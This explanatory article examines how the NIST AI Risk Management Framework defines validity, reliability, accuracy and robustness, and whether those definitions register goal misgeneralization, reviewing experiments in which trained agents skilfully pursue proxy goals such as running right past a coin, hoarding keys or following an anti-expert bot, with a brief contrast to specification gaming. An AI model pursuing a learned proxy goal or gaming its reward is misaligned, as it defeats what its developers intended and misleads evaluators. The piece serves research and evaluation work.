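# How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework defines validity, reliability and robustness, and whether those definitions register a system that competently pursues the wrong goal

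## What is the NIST framework, and what is a misgeneralized goal?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. NIST treats the first, "valid and reliable", as the base for the other six.

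Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system stays skilful when its surroundings change but uses that skill to pursue a goal its developers never intended. AI safety researchers have produced and studied this failure in trained systems. It is awkward for testers, who mostly measure how well a system does its job, because the system does something other than its job very well. NIST defines robustness as maintaining a "level of performance" in varied circumstances, and it is not obvious what level such a system has maintained.

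### Who wrote the framework, and who has to follow it

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that sets technical standards. The law firm Goodwin Procter describes it as "non-regulatory" in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026). Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to the executive summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST then asked the public for information, held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

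The AI RMF is voluntary and carries no penalty of its own, whereas the European Union's AI Act binds companies and can lead to fines. TechTarget's *Compare AI risk management frameworks from NIST and beyond* draws this contrast and says the NIST framework is the one organisations use most often when planning AI systems. (The article also says it was "designed for government applications", which conflicts with NIST's description of a framework for organisations of all sizes in all sectors.) Voluntary guidance can still influence companies. Writing about a related NIST draft on cybersecurity, Goodwin Procter's lawyers observe that customers, investors and regulators tend to think better of organisations that follow such documents. If so, NIST's definition of "reliable" may shape what a company tests for and what it then tells its customers.

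The framework's core has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides each into categories and subcategories of actions. Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts X-rays by urgency.

- Under Govern, the hospital decides who answers for the software and what its rules for AI are. This function runs through everything else.
- Under Map, it sets down what the software is for, where it will run and what could go wrong.
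- Under Measure, it tests the software and keeps watching it, with numbers where numbers exist and with other kinds of assessment where they don't.
- Under Manage, it acts on what it has learned: it deploys the software, limits it, repairs it or withdraws it.

The hospital could miss a misgeneralized goal by describing the system's purpose too loosely under Map or by choosing the wrong tests under Measure, and the first mistake often leads to the second.

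NIST calls these checks TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The four words overlap in ordinary use. Roughly, testing means running the system and recording what it does, and evaluation means judging the record. Verification means checking the system against its written specification, such as whether X-ray software returns an answer within the two seconds its contract requires. Validation means checking that the system serves its intended use, such as getting urgent scans to a doctor sooner. Software can pass verification and fail validation if the specification omits something that matters.

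NIST's roadmap for the framework lists expanded TEVV work among its top priorities, including new benchmarks, testbeds and standard methods. In August 2026, NIST was taking comments on a draft four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Seven characteristics, one of them the base

The seven characteristics appear in the framework's third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). A trustworthy system is:

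1. valid and reliable, which in brief means that it does what its intended use requires and keeps doing it;
2. safe, so that under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
3. secure and resilient, so that it withstands attacks and unexpected changes or recovers from them;
4. accountable and transparent, so that people who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs;
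5. explainable and interpretable, so that people can learn how it reached a decision and why;
6. privacy-enhanced;
7. fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST also shows the characteristics of trustworthy AI in a diagram. "Valid and reliable" runs along the bottom as the base for the others, and "accountable and transparent" stands upright at the side because it relates to all of them. In the caption, NIST calls validity and reliability "a necessary condition of trustworthiness". Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST acknowledges that the characteristics trade off against one another and that they rarely all apply in every setting. Validity and reliability are presumably the exception. An X-ray sorter that lacks either is not trustworthy, however private and secure it is.

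A valid and reliable system can still fall short, since NIST also names accurate but opaque systems, and secure but unfair ones, as undesirable. But because NIST places validity and reliability at the base, it matters more how one reads their definitions. If a wrong goal counts as a failure of validity or reliability, a system that has one fails at the base, and no strength elsewhere can make up for it. Otherwise, an evaluator has to catch the fault under another heading or with a check that NIST never described.

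NIST sets no threshold values for the characteristics. It wants people to use their own judgement in choosing the metrics and thresholds for each one. Two organisations could therefore both follow the framework faithfully, measure different things, and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

### A framework under revision

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2026 its resource pages carried a notice that AI RMF 1.0 "is being updated", and the notice was still there in late August. The pages also list an instruction from the White House, given in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, to eliminate the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Section 3.1, which defines validity, reliability, accuracy and robustness, mentions none of those subjects, so the instruction does not require changing the definitions.

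Businesses that have built on the framework seem to expect light editing. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to Commerce Department officials about the "targeted modifications" they expected, and asked the department to keep the framework's core structure and functions (*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). NIST could still reword section 3.1, but no revised text was known as of early December 2026, so this section uses the January 2023 wording.

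Recent NIST titles use "super intelligence (SI)" where older ones use "artificial intelligence (AI)", as in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026). An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to make this change, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order gives SI the same coverage as the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term does not mean a more powerful class of machine. Agencies do not have to alter historical documents, and the AI RMF has kept its name on NIST's website.

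### How a system comes to have the wrong goal

NIST's executive summary describes an AI system as one that can produce predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of objectives". This wording relies on the assumption that the system pursues the objectives it was given. That assumption is fairly safe for conventional software, because a programmer has written out what the program does, but it can fail for a trained system.

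Training means adjusting a system automatically using feedback. The system does something, a scoring rule assigns a number to what it did, and an algorithm changes the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds the behaviour can be very good, though nobody has specified it step by step. For systems that act in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game, the number is called the reward.

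Developers use a reward to train a system, while a performance measure is the number testers use to judge it, during training or afterwards. Developers might reward a game-playing program with points and then judge it by those same points, or testers might ignore the points and count how many levels it finished. Testers have to choose a measure before they can say how well the program performed.

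The intended goal is what the developers want the system to achieve, in training and afterwards. They cannot install it directly. They can only reward behaviour that serves it, and that behaviour often serves other goals equally well. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training, but not in every situation the system will meet later. A system's "goal" here means the outcomes its behaviour reliably brings about across a range of starting points and obstacles. The term implies nothing about wishes or an inner life.

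A proxy goal can go unnoticed as long as conditions stay the same. Problems arise under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. For example, the hospital might buy a new scanner or begin to treat many more children. NIST warns of the general problem in the executive summary, saying that the data behind AI systems can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly, and affect how the systems function in ways that are hard to understand.

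In the standard example, researchers trained an agent (a program that chooses its own actions) to fetch a coin in a video game. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right-hand end. The agent learned to run right, past obstacles and monsters, and collected the coin each time it reached the end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, as skillfully as before.

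Every reward the agent received in training was correct, because it had reached the coin each time. But "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level, so nothing in the feedback favoured the first goal over the second. More training on the same levels would have made the agent faster and surer without settling which goal it had learned. A level where the two goals call for visibly different behaviour later settled the question. Such a test is a separating condition, and the agent had not encountered one in training.

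### Two failures that look similar

Specification gaming also ends with a capable system doing something its developers did not want, but the cause is faulty feedback. Suppose the designers of the coin game had forgotten to remove the coin once the agent touched it, so that each further touch earned another reward. An agent trained on that game might well stand still and touch the coin forever. It would earn an enormous reward in both the training levels and new ones, and anyone who watched it play for a minute could see the problem. The designers would then need to fix the scoring rule. In the real experiment, the rule was already correct. It rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, and it still did so when the coin moved, so an agent that missed the coin got no reward.

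The developers of the coin agent can fairly be faulted for training it on levels that were all alike, but that is a fault in the choice of situations, not in the feedback. Feedback counts as correct here if the developers would stand by every score it gave in the situations that came up in training. That is easy to establish for a game with one coin. When a system's feedback comes from thousands of human judgements about what makes a good answer, some scores will be mistaken, and it can be hard to tell whether an unwanted habit came from those or from correct scores that didn't rule it out.

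The other related concept is capability failure, in which a system loses its competence in a new situation and so achieves no goal well. A coin agent with this fault might meet an unfamiliar background, mistime its jumps and fall into the first pit. It would miss the coin, the right-hand end of the level and any other target, whereas the agent that runs right misses only the coin. If testers count only coins, both agents may get a low score, perhaps the same one. To tell them apart, testers would have to watch the play or measure something else, such as how far to the right each agent got.

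Most of NIST's seven characteristics have no bearing on this agent. It doesn't invade anyone's privacy or treat anyone unfairly, and it hasn't been attacked. It isn't unsafe in NIST's sense, because an uncollected coin doesn't endanger life or property, although the same fault in a vehicle might. Interpretability comes closer, since NIST connects it with why a system made a decision, but an evaluator would need some reason to ask that about an agent that had passed every level it was trained on. That leaves the base, "valid and reliable", and the terms NIST explains under it. If an organisation took on the coin agent, worked through the AI RMF in good faith and ran its tests, what would a NIST-style evaluation record about the agent?

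## What exactly do the NIST definitions say?

Section 3.1 of the AI RMF defines validation, reliability, accuracy and robustness in six short paragraphs. NIST borrowed all four definitions. The definition of validation comes from ISO 9000:2015, a quality-management vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The other three come from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and that NIST cites by its number, TS 5723.

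Five questions help to analyse such a definition: what does the evaluator judge, against what standard, under which conditions, for how long, and on what evidence? The organisation running the tests has to answer any that the definition leaves open.

### The four definitions, piece by piece

Validation is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a system has met "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". To validate the X-ray sorter, somebody writes down its intended use, works out what that use requires, and collects evidence that the software meets those requirements. The definition has no time limit, and the only conditions it sets are those the intended use implies.

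Validation is also something people do, whereas reliability, accuracy and robustness are properties a system has to some degree. NIST calls a trustworthy system "valid" but never defines validity. Presumably a valid system has passed validation or would pass it.

Reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a "given time interval" and "under given conditions". An evaluator therefore has to specify the requirement, the time interval and the conditions. NIST adds that reliability concerns the conditions of expected use and a period that can be as long as the system's whole life, but it doesn't specify the requirement, which comes from outside the system. If the hospital requires the sorter to flag urgent scans, the sorter's reliability depends on whether it flags them. If the contract requires only an answer within two seconds, a sorter that gives random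 answers in one second performs as required.

Accuracy is the "closeness of results" to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", where the results are observations, computations or estimates. For the sorter, the accepted values would probably be the judgements of experienced radiologists. Someone must already have decided which quantity matters, because software that guessed each patient's age from the X-ray could be extremely accurate without helping to sort by urgency. The definition fits the coin agent less well. The agent's jumps aren't estimates of anything, so an evaluator would first have to invent a true value to compare them with.

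Robustness is a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The word "its" means that an evaluator compares the system with its own performance in other circumstances, rather than with a requirement, as for reliability. Suppose the sorter flags 92 of every 100 urgent scans from the hospital's old scanner. If it flags 91 from the new scanner, it has kept its level of performance, and if it flags 55, it hasn't. A much worse sorter that flags 55 from each scanner would also be robust by this definition, even though it misses too many urgent scans for a hospital to want it.

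Validation and reliability are meant to rule out the bad sorter, so that result isn't absurd. But the definition of robustness alone doesn't specify what a system is for, or even what "performance" measures, which could be the share of urgent scans flagged or the number of scans processed per hour.

| | Validation | Reliability | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the evaluator judges** | Whether the system meets requirements | An item's ability to perform | Results: observations, computations, estimates | A system's ability to keep up its performance |
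| **Standard** | Requirements for a specific intended use or application | "As required", without failure | True values, or values accepted as true | The system's own level of performance |
| **Conditions** | None stated, though the intended use implies some | "Given conditions" | None stated | "A variety of circumstances" |
| **Time** | None stated | A "given time interval" | None stated | None stated |
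| **Evidence** | "Objective evidence" | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| **Reference to what the system is for** | Yes: "intended use" | Indirect: "as required" | No | No |

An evaluator can make accuracy and robustness reflect the system's purpose by measuring something tied to that purpose, such as whether it flags urgent scans, but neither definition requires this.

### The sentences around the definitions

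NIST surrounds the borrowed definitions with sentences of its own, and much of what it asks about new situations is in them.

The NIST framework's definition of robustness begins "Robustness or generalizability", treating the two as one thing. Machine-learning researchers often keep them apart. They tend to use "generalization" for how well a system handles examples it wasn't trained on, even ones from the same source, and "robustness" for how well it copes with disturbances or a change of source. A sorter that does well on fresh scans from the old scanner but badly on scans from the new one generalizes in the narrower sense without being robust. The pairing seems to be NIST's own, because a catalogue summary of ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* lists robustness among its terms but not generalizability. For the coin agent, using a single word for both also hides the fact that a skill and a goal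 can carry over to new levels separately.

NIST also brings up generalization under accuracy, where it says measures of accuracy should "demonstrate external validity", which it explains as "generalizable beyond the training conditions". External validity is normally a property of a result. For example, the results of a drug trial on healthy young men have little external validity if doctors plan to prescribe the drug to frail old women. For the sorter, this means an accuracy figure should still hold outside the setting where the developers measured it.

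In the same paragraph, however, NIST also asks for realistic test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use", and it doesn't say which request takes priority. The two requests agree if the hospital already knows that it will buy a new scanner, because the expected conditions then go beyond the training conditions. They differ if the hospital expects future scans to look like the training data. A representative test set would then contain few unusual scans, and a good score on it would show little about how the sorter handles them.

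NIST also recognises that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension with one another". A sorter tuned closely to the old scanner's images may be more accurate than a more general one on those images but less accurate on any others.

NIST writes that robustness covers uses "not initially anticipated". It requires a system to "perform exactly as it does under expected uses" and also to minimise potential harm to people when operating in an unexpected setting. Those requirements can conflict. Suppose the hospital's sorter learned only from scans of adults and now receives scans of children. Performing exactly as before would mean continuing to give urgency scores, but withholding them and sending every child's scan straight to a doctor might do more to limit harm. A sorter that did this would meet the requirement about harm without maintaining its level of performance.

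The harm requirement adds a standard outside the system, which the ISO definition of robustness lacks. An evaluator can check whether anyone got hurt without knowing how the system used to perform. But a system can fail at its purpose without causing harm. A robot that wanders off and does nothing useful may be harmless, and so is an agent that leaves a coin behind in a video game.

NIST returns to purpose when it discusses systems already in use. It says organisations often assess their validity and reliability through testing or monitoring that "confirms a system is performing as intended". Apart from the ISO definition of validation, this is the only place in section 3.1 where the word "intended" occurs. An intention belongs to the people behind a system, so "as intended" comes closer to addressing the goal than "level of performance" does. But NIST is describing common practice rather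 than setting a rule, and the sentence doesn't mention robustness. NIST leaves the evaluator to find out whose intention counts and how precisely anyone has stated it.

Similar phrases appear elsewhere in the framework. In NIST's table matching the AI RMF with a draft management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, under Measure 4.2, experts help check that a system performs "consistently as intended". Under Manage 1.1, an organisation determines whether the system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives". NIST clearly cares what systems are for, but it didn't include that concern in its definition of robustness.

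### Where the wording came from

TS 5723 is a vocabulary for any field that uses information technology, not specifically for AI, and is nine pages long according to ISO (2022). Its definitions come from existing ISO and IEC collections. Where several were available, the compilers chose the best fit, and they sometimes kept more than one for different fields. This background helps to explain the robustness definition. People naturally ask whether a payroll database keeps performing well under a heavy load, but hardly anyone would ask whether it had picked up a different aim, because its programmers wrote out what it does.

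Other standards define robustness in terms of correctness. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, quotes a 2010 definition in which a robust system can "function correctly" despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. In ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model that covers AI systems, a robust system maintains "its level of functional correctness under any circumstances", as quoted by the software-quality site arc42. The site also notes that "performance" is ambiguous, since software engineers typically use it to mean how fast a program runs, whereas people in AI usually mean how good its outputs are.

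The term "functional correctness" prompts the evaluator to look for a specification, which "its level of performance" does not, although somebody still has to say what counts as correct. The quality model also treats robustness as part of reliability, as ISO/IEC (2023) explain in a standard on testing neural networks. If reliability means performing "as required", then under this model a robust system has a requirement to meet. NIST instead has accuracy and robustness contribute to validity.

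NIST's definition of robustness is similar to ISO/IEC's. ISO/IEC 22989:2022, the general vocabulary for AI, also defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance, but under "any" circumstances rather than "a variety" of them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an earlier report on neural networks, approached robustness in much the same way. No finite set of tests could prove that a complex system meets the "any circumstances" standard. NIST's "variety" standard is achievable, but an evaluator might claim a system meets it after trying three scanners.

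### What NIST changed in its drafts

NIST's initial draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, published on 17 March 2022, gave quite different definitions. It called a model reliable if it "consistently generates the same results" within acceptable statistical error. By that test, a sorter that marks every scan urgent is perfectly reliable. A robust model was one that had little sensitivity to uncontrolled factors and kept working when its components had faults. The sentences on faults are almost identical to the entry for *system robustness* in ATIS's telecommunications glossary. NIST mentioned generalization only by saying that measures of robustness might include errors on new datasets.

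The March draft defined accuracy as the degree to which a model correctly captured "a relationship that exists within training data". An agent trained on the coin game would do well by this definition, because reaching the right-hand end of its training levels did go together with reward.

In the March draft, NIST also warned that current machine-learning methods could not guarantee that a model had captured a causal relationship, and it told organisations to consider the risks if the inferred relationship was not valid. In the overview, it wrote that AI systems sometimes fail to operate as intended because they rely on patterns in data "rather than a true understanding of what causes those patterns". This is close to how a proxy goal arises in such an agent, since the coin caused the reward and the right-hand end only coincided with it.

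Some reviewers wanted less emphasis on machine learning. Commenting on the March text, the Responsible AI Institute (RAII) asked why the definition of accuracy referred to machine-learning models when NIST claimed to cover a wide range of AI. The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), followed on 18 August. It replaced NIST's own definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness with those of TS 5723, which had been published the month before and apply to any kind of system. NIST also removed the warning about causes from the discussion of accuracy, and did not restore it to section 3.1 of the final version.

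The switch improved the definition of reliability, because "as required" gave evaluators a standard that "the same results" had lacked. For robustness, it replaced insensitivity to changes with a maintained level of performance, and neither wording refers to a purpose. In August, NIST also described systems that fail to generalize beyond their training data as "not robust".

At this stage NIST had not defined validation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) summarised validity in the draft as a combination of accuracy and robustness, and noted that NIST had not ranked the seven characteristics. Under the August draft, a system could seemingly be "valid" if its results were close to accepted values and it maintained its performance, even if nobody had stated its intended use.

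Comments on the August draft show which parts troubled readers:

- Amazon Web Services found that NIST had misquoted TS 5723 on safety, by adding words about physical and psychological harm. NIST removed them from the final text. It also changed "an AI system" in the robustness definition to "a system".
- One request in CalypsoAI's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a comment from an AI security company, was for NIST to say what kinds of operating conditions organisations should test for, such as bad weather or deliberate attacks. The final definition still has only "a variety of circumstances".
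- Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to language that implied a single intended use. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), they argued that a general-purpose model has many uses and that looking at one could hide risks in the rest. The August text of Map 1.1 began with "Intended purpose". The final text begins with "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses", which is close to what they had asked for.

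In January 2023, NIST made validation the first definition in the section and showed "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. It also added requests for external validity and for test sets that represent expected use. Validation was the last of the four definitions to be added, and it is the only one that explicitly refers to what a system is for. Its wording is singular, "a specific intended use", despite the Berkeley comment. Under this definition a system cannot be valid in general, so a company that sells a general chatbot would have to validate it for each use separately.

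The late addition probably also explains a slip in the published text. Just after citing ISO 9000 for validation, NIST says that reliability is defined "in the same standard", which would mean ISO 9000, but it gives TS 5723 as the source.

### An AI system and its "given" objectives

All four definitions apply to an "AI system", and NIST also changed how it explained that term. In March 2022, it defined artificial intelligence as algorithmic processes that "learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner", without mentioning objectives. In August, it switched to a machine-based system that can generate predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It adapted this wording from ISO/IEC 22989 and a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of AI many governments use. The August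 definition leaves out learning, and neither version covers objectives that a system acquires by learning.

The final version has "a given set of objectives", without "human-defined". The omission may allow for objectives that another program sets, but "given" still implies that they come from outside the system. NIST's definition therefore has a term for the objective that the coin agent's developers gave it, but none for the goal it acquired in training.

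NIST wrote the sentence to settle what its framework covers, so it needn't include a theory of training. An evaluator can still compare the given objective with what a system does. But an evaluator who has terms for the objective and for performance, and none for a goal the system acquired in training, will tend to describe any mismatch as poor performance.

The Berkeley researchers also asked NIST to expand the Playbook, the framework's companion collection of suggested actions, to cover cases where a system "meets its literal goals" and still causes harm. Their example was a social-media algorithm that maximises engagement by showing people extremist content. They proposed that organisations ask what perverse behaviour their chosen objectives might encourage. That question is useful for specification gaming, but the coin agent's developers would have found nothing perverse in the objective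 "get the coin".

In November 2023, ten months after NIST released version 1.0, the OECD revised its definition to refer to "explicit or implicit objectives". The objectives no longer have to be "given" or "human-defined". An implicit objective could be one that nobody wrote down but that the training data or the reward favours, so the new wording fits trained systems much better. The wording still doesn't identify the coin agent's fault, because getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end could both count as implicit objectives in the training levels. If NIST adopts the OECD's wording in its revision, an evaluator will at least be able to list "reach the right-hand end" among the agent's objectives, but someone will still have to check that list against what the developers wanted.

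## What have experiments shown about competent systems with the wrong goal?

To check whether a system does what its developers wanted, researchers must distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill or bad luck. Two groups published definitions for this purpose in 2022, and later studies usually cite both.

### Two working definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2021) defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent using rewards. Under this definition, an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment but still behaves as if it were pursuing some goal.

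"Behaves as if" is vague, so they compare two probabilities instead. They take the path that a system follows in one run, written τ (the Greek letter tau), and calculate how probable it would be if it came from something that pursues a goal, and how probable if it came from something that doesn't.

They call a system that pursues a goal an agent. Nobody knows in advance which goal it has, so the calculation covers a whole set of candidates. Each candidate goal R has a weight, η_agt(R), for how plausible it is before anyone watches the system. Each also has a probability, p_agt(τ | R), which is the chance that a system pursuing R would take this path. Multiplying the two for every goal and adding up the results gives the "agent mixture":

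p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

A device, by contrast, follows a fixed rule that nobody has optimized for anything, such as "turn left at every wall". The same calculation over all the possible rules d gives the "device mixture":

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if a system earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, for the paths τ it takes there. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing a goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the system is following an arbitrary rule. For example, a mouse seeking the top right corner of a maze would always take the shortest route there, wherever it started, and very few arbitrary rules would produce the same behavior. The path also helps identify the goal, because the probability that the system is pursuing reward R, given its path,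 is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), where η_agt(R) is the prior probability of R.

Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they built to imitate four kinds of behaviour. In the two middle columns below, a lower number means a more probable path.

| Behaviour on the grid | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability that the path came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
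| Goes to the target, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the target's old position after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation identifies the random wanderer. It gives the same value, 0.9999, to a path that ends in the wrong place and a path that ends in the right one, which is correct because both pursue a goal. Distinguishing them requires the reward.

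The method has been of little practical use beyond the grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose and that the calculations soon become intractable in larger environments. For their video-game agents, they proposed a goal that would explain the behaviour and, in one case, tested it against a rival goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed a definition that covers any learning system, with or without a reward. It has three parts, all of which concern the new situation in which testers try the system:

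- The system is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues call a system "capable" of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training a system from scratch. A better prompt or a little extra training counts as tuning. They call behaviour "consistent with a goal" if one can view the system as performing well at that goal without any tuning. They describe their account of capability as provisional, and they don't require the system to represent its goal internally.

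The definitions differ mainly in their capability requirement. Suppose testers replace the coin in the video game with one that the agent's network can't detect, and the agent runs straight past it to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues' definition applies because the agent's reward is low and its path is purposeful. But if no quick tuning could get the agent to that coin, Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

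Both definitions measure failure against the intended goal. Under one, failure means low reward on the developers' scoring rule, and Shah and colleagues take the intended goal from the same rule. An agent that runs to the end of a level and misses the coin has failed only because the developers wanted it to get the coin. An evaluator therefore needs a score for the intended goal in the new situation and evidence that the system is doing something else well.

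Shah and colleagues' definition also covers classifiers, such as the hospital's X-ray sorter. They cite an earlier study in which software for detecting pneumonia was more likely to report it in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. They suggest one could say that the software's goal was to detect the hospital. Calling this a goal is more debatable than it is for an agent that runs and jumps. Langosco and colleagues consider skills and goals difficult to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples, but they think a formal distinction is possible in reinforcement learning.

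### What the game-playing agents did

The coin game is CoinRun, part of Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels by algorithm so that agents can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random place, the agents usually ran past it.

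An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some, so the researchers worked out how many an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, ten training runs and 1,000 test games. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

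The failure was easy to reduce by varying the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues' agents generalized much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere.

The agent's exact wrong goal is harder to identify. "Reach the wall at the end of the level" and "move right" call for the same behaviour in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, which supports "move right". The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions at the wall,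 and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The same training process therefore produced two components that favoured different wrong outcomes.

In another Procgen game, the agent is a mouse in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The reward had been correct in every training maze, but the agent could not have learned from it whether colour or shape mattered. As Langosco and colleagues point out, choosing the gem is therefore wrong only if the developers wanted lines.

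Their third game, Keys and Chests, rewards an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. The agent had learned to pursue keys, which were a means to the intended goal, and kept doing so when more keys no longer helped.

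Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a different kind of environment, where it had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it was often accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. In testing, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. Over 100 test runs it scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

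The same agent can also fail by losing its skill. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that is stuck or moving randomly usually ends up with a reward of about 0 or 1, so the competent failure led to a lower reward. Another team had built the agent to study how agents learn from others, not to produce failures, and the reward was correct throughout.

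The shield experiment changed only the length of the game. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Collecting a shield earns no points. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth having. They then let these agents play for 200 steps. In these longer games, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

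The short-game agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps, but they didn't ignore apples completely. Shah and colleagues place them somewhere in the middle of a spectrum that runs from "prefer shields when monsters are about" to "always prefer shields". A goal can evidently be partly wrong, which tends to be harder to see in the coin experiment.

An agent can also cause the change in conditions itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' grids, where the reward was again correct, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped. Trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it chopped down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

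### Why training can favour a proxy

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions, which fail when something changes. Second, there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later.

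These conditions are not sufficient, because an agent that meets both might still learn the intended goal. That depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, as a direction is simpler than a small object that moves about, or because the agent succeeds at it more often, as with collecting keys compared with opening chests.

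In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) restate the conditions as a training environment that is not diverse enough, or a proxy. This nearly reverses the condition that training be varied, but both versions are partly right because they concern different kinds of variety. The CoinRun levels varied greatly in their pits, walls and monsters, which made the agent skilful, but the coin's position never varied, which left the agent's goal undetermined. More variety in the obstacles would have improved the agent's running and jumping without making the coin any more important to it.

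Of the studies discussed here, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to find out what these biases favour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes that each contained one object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned to seek a single object, and the other 96 learned to seek one and were then trained on a second, which was sometimes the same. The reward was correct, in that an agent gained a point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other move.

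Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 games for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Training had given the agents no guidance on such choices. To test whether the choices were still coherent, the researchers gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs. For the remaining quarter, the scores predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object the agent reached more often. The agents' choices were therefore largely coherent, even in situations unlike any in their training.

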